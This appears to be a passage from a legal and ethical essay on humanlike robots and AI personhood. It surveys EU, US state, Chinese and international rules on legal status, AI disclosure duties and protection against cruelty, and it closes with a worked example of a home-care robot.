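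In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. They argued that giving a robot the status of a natural person would give it human rights, such as rights to dignity and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued that a robot could not have the status of a company either, because a company is directed by human beings. They also thought science fiction had led the Parliament to overrate robots.

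The objection about human rights addresses something the Parliament had not proposed. A status that consists of paying damages does not include a right to dignity, just as a ship does not gain that right when a court arrests it. The point about companies is stronger, because a manufacturer could shift liability to a robot with a small fund. One of the Parliament's other options was to limit the liability of manufacturers who contributed to such a fund. A badly injured cyclist might then get less than from an ordinary lawsuit.

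The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. The EU has also extended its product liability rules to software, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured cyclist will therefore still have to sue a person or a company.

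The 2017 resolution touched on appearance in an annex, which contained a model licence for designers. Under the licence, designers were to make sure that people could identify robots as robots, but the licence never became law.

### Sophia's citizenship

Eight months after the Parliament's vote, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made the robot Sophia a citizen. Critics quickly pointed out that Sophia had appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, and that migrant workers who had spent decades in the country had little hope of citizenship.

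The grant seems to have had no legal effect. The government did not explain what rights or duties came with it, and Saudi nationality law covers human beings who qualify by birth, marriage or naturalisation. Taken literally, the grant would also have made Hanson Robotics the owner of a Saudi citizen, which would conflict with the kingdom's abolition of slavery in 1962.

Sophia is therefore a poor precedent for robot rights. The case is closer to the legend of Caligula's horse, because the government insulted the people who lacked what it pretended to give a machine. Sophia's face surely explains the choice, although no rule about appearance was involved. It is hard to imagine a government honouring D, a program in a data centre, in the same way.

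### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's adds land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases.

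Some bills that would deny legal status to AI also list many other non-human entities, because their sponsors were thinking mainly about nature. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), by Tony Rost, describes how voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, a state legislator introduced a bill against granting legal status to non-human entities, including AI. That bill and a similar one in South Carolina had not become law by the end of June 2026.

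Tennessee's April 2026 law is the most explicit about robots. According to a summary by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". This covers all four test cases, whatever they look like and whether or not they have minds.

A similar bill in Oklahoma passed the state's House of Representatives by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, presented it as a defence of "basic human dignity" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026). The bill then stalled in the state Senate, though Maynard told reporters he might bring back some of its ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

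Legislators in Ohio and Missouri went further and proposed laws declaring that AI is not sentient. Ohio's House Bill 469 says AI systems do not have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", as quoted in The Regulatory Review. Its text defines AI broadly enough to include machines as well as software, and it would also bar AI systems from marrying. The bill was still pending in June 2026. Missouri's version, the AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act, died when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr, a tracker of AI rules.

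According to News From The States, the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, gave two reasons for it. He said that human beings are made in the image of God and synthetic intelligence is not, and that courts should be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The experts who opposed electronic personhood had a similar fear that people would use machines to avoid responsibility.

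That fear justifies keeping companies liable for their machines, but it does not require a law about consciousness. A legislature can grant or withhold legal personhood, but a law passed in Ohio would not stop B from feeling pain. If B were built there under such a law, a judge might have to disregard the best evidence that it was suffering.

Rost mainly objects that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years, or to reconsider them if a body such as the US National Academies reports that the science has changed. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. Rost thinks this chance is too low to require precautions. It seems high enough to require some, though "inner experience" could mean something much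 fainter than the mind of B.

The law can deny a robot personhood and still protect it. Animals are not persons under Idaho law, but the state punishes cruelty to them. Even in Tennessee, the legislature could ban tormenting B without calling it a person.

### The European duty to disclose

In the EU, someone can sell a robot with a perfect human face as long as people are told what it is. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

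This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A different duty, to mark AI-generated content, applies from 2 December to systems that were already on the market, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a robot is a machine, while close imitation of a living thing makes it less obvious. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives a dancing robot with exposed machinery as an obvious case.

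Manufacturers cannot count on the exception if the robot's likely users include children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities who might find its nature less obvious. A care robot may therefore have to tell users what it is, even if it has a steel head. The law firm Gleiss Lutz also counts care robots among the products the duty affects.

Providers can choose how to inform people, for example in writing or through a spoken greeting, but a sentence in the terms and conditions does not count. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but expects reminders when users are vulnerable or likely to become attached. The robot must also disclose what it is if someone asks or seems confused about it.

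The duty thus affects a robot's appearance only indirectly, since a more lifelike robot is more likely to need a notice. Whether the robot has a mind makes no difference. A, B and C would all have to identify themselves, and so would D whenever it talked to people.

A separate rule in the AI Act requires labels on deep fakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video. The rule might apply to a companion robot that speaks in a real woman's voice, but it is unlikely to apply to a silicone copy of her face. People who use AI privately are exempt, so a man who kept a robot copy of his former partner at home would not have to label anything.

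### China's rules on humanlike services

China's rules target machines that form emotional relationships with their users. Five government agencies issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that before launching a humanlike service, a provider must assess its safety and report to the provincial authorities. The provider must do so again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

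An earlier draft of the rules covered services that simulate human personality traits and interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio and video, according to AI Spectrum India. If the final scope is similar, a talking companion such as UBTech's U1 is probably covered because of its conversation, not its silicone skin, and a lifelike robot that never spoke might not be covered.

The draft also forbade providers to imitate an elderly user's relatives. This rule applies to the woman with dementia who greets her robot carer as her nephew, if the company programmed the robot to play along. It would help less if she made the mistake on her own.

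### Principles that concern the robot's design

In UNESCO's non-binding 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, member states agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality. They also agreed that people should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, and should be able to refuse the AI system and ask for a human instead. A government could make the difference clear by requiring a notice or by limiting how humanlike robots look. The right to refuse would help a patient who finds her robot repulsive, as long as the human alternative does not cost her more.

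A group of experts, including Joanna Bryson, drew up the British principles of robotics at a 2010 workshop for the research councils that fund British science. According to the fourth of their five principles, robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not make them deceptive to exploit vulnerable users. Their machine nature should be transparent. In their commentary, the experts accept that a robot may give an impression of feeling or intelligence, so long as users can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is.

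The principle does apply to a robot's body, but it forbids a convincing likeness only if the designers use it to exploit vulnerable people.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a stricter rule in 2016. He named it after a British law of 1865 under which somebody had to walk in front of a motor vehicle carrying a red flag. Walsh's "Turing red flag" law has two parts:

1. Designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else.
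2. The system should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

The first part applies directly to the robot's appearance. A would break this part even if it told everyone it was a robot, because a passer-by who didn't hear this would still take it for a person. Dennett and Pasquale had a similar aim in their later proposals against counterfeit people.

No legislature has adopted Walsh's rule for robots. California has had a law against deceptive bots since 2019, but it covers only online bots used to sell something or influence a vote.

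### Mamak's three groups of measures

Human likeness in a robot consists of separate features, so a law can permit some and forbid others. For example, a robot can have lifelike skin but a flat voice. Kamil Mamak, who argued that humanoids should have more legal protection than robot dogs, has sorted measures on human likeness into three groups. The first covers humanlike features that might be banned, the second covers features that designers should use with caution, and the third consists of positive changes to counter the harm that likeness causes.

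Other writers' complaints suggest two good candidates for a ban. One is a robot that copies a real person's face and voice without her permission, and the other is a sex robot that simulates resistance or looks like a child. Banning them would sacrifice little of value, and we can see what is wrong with them without a theory of machine minds.

Expressions of pain fit the second group better. A legislature could hardly ban them outright, because a robot's wince can teach medical students to be gentle as well as manipulate lonely customers. It would have to regulate what companies use them for, which takes more supervision than checking a product before sale.

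The third group could include companion robots that do not all look like young women, or a standard mark that lets firefighters recognise a robot in smoke. It could also include changes unrelated to the robot itself, such as a rule that care homes must use some of the hours a robot saves to give residents human company. These changes are attractive because they take nothing away from users who benefit from a humanlike robot. However, they cost money, and manufacturers have little reason to pay for people to visit care home residents.

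Mamak also proposes giving robots with a human shape extra protection. This is compatible with restricting human features, because the restrictions govern what companies may build and the protection governs how people may treat the robots. A country could allow few lifelike robots and still forbid people to beat them in the street.

### Four kinds of rule

Most of these laws and proposals, other than those about legal status, fall into four kinds. Each kind suits some arguments about quasi-human robots much better than others.

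| Rule | Arguments it serves best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manufacture | The slavery argument and the full rights dilemma, if the ban concerns minds; counterfeit people, if it concerns looks | Robots that already exist |
| Limit on likeness | Counterfeit people, fraud on patients, and Flattery's case against apparent feeling | Minds without human faces, and deception by voice alone |
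| Duty of disclosure | Counterfeit people, and the patient's right to choose | People who forget, or who know the truth and are exploited anyway |
| Rule against cruelty | The indirect argument, and direct protection for a robot that can suffer | Deception, and servitude under a kind owner |

A ban on manufacture needs the most careful definition. A ban on robots that look human would stop A, which has no claims of its own, and allow D, which does. A ban on machines that have or might have minds would stop D and allow A. This second ban could serve the moratorium that Metzinger wants, or Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy against unclear cases, but inspectors would have to check for minds, which no agreed test can detect. Because appearance is much easier to inspect, governments may be tempted to ban the wrong robots on that basis.

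Limiting how human a robot can look takes less away from users than a ban, because the robot can still lift, carry and clean. It also keeps people who never see a disclosure notice from mistaking the robot for a human. But if every robot had to look like a machine, an owner would find it easier to ignore the distress of one that could have a real mind. For this reason, Schwitzgebel and Garza want a robot's appearance to match its moral status.

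Of the four, disclosure costs manufacturers the least and is the only one the EU has made law. It works well for the receptionist who wants to know who is calling. It does not stop people from beating robots, and it does little for the customer in van der Rijt and colleagues' argument, who already knows that a machine is apologising to her but cannot reach a person.

Of the four rules, only the one against cruelty governs how owners treat a robot after they buy it. Legislators could justify this rule for A because it protects human character, and for B because it protects B from pain. They would draft the two versions differently, because a rule meant to protect human character might allow painless erasure, which could be the worst thing an owner can do to B.

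### One robot in one home

Suppose a company sells a home-care robot with a face as lifelike as the U1's and arms strong enough to lift a person out of bed. As in case A, the robot has no mind. A woman in Lyon buys it for her 84-year-old mother, a widow with dementia who lives alone.

If France had banned robots that look human, the widow would never mistake the robot for her nephew. The company could probably sell her one with the same arms and a plainer head, so she could keep the help with lifting and lose only whatever comfort the humanlike face would have given her. But legislators would have to specify how plain the head must be, so in practice the ban would soon become a limit on how human a robot may look.

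A rule could require robots to have a visibly mechanical head, which would help the widow recognize the robot by day. In the dark, though, she might hear its warm voice and think her nephew had come, so the rule would have to cover the voice as well.

Through the AI Act, French law now requires the robot to disclose what it is. It tells both women when it arrives. The daughter understands and can decide whether to keep it, but the widow has forgotten by the next morning. Since the European Commission expects a system to identify itself whenever a user seems confused, the robot might have to tell her several times a day that it is a robot, not a visitor. A permanent badge on its chest would be kinder, if she can read it and remember what it means.

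A rule against cruelty would not affect the widow's belief. It would apply to her grandson if he kicked the robot indoors to amuse his friends, but a ban that covered only public violence would not. The widow might hit the robot because she is frightened when it washes her, and any sensible rule would exempt her.

In case B, the robot has a mind, though nothing in the flat looks different. The notice and the mechanical head do not protect it. The rule against cruelty protects it from the grandson, but may not stop the daughter from returning it to the company for erasure after her mother dies. A ban on manufacture comes too late for a robot already in the flat. If the family lived in Tennessee, the robot could not go to court as a person to stop the erasure. Somebody else would need the legal power to act for it, and would have to find out about the erasure in time.
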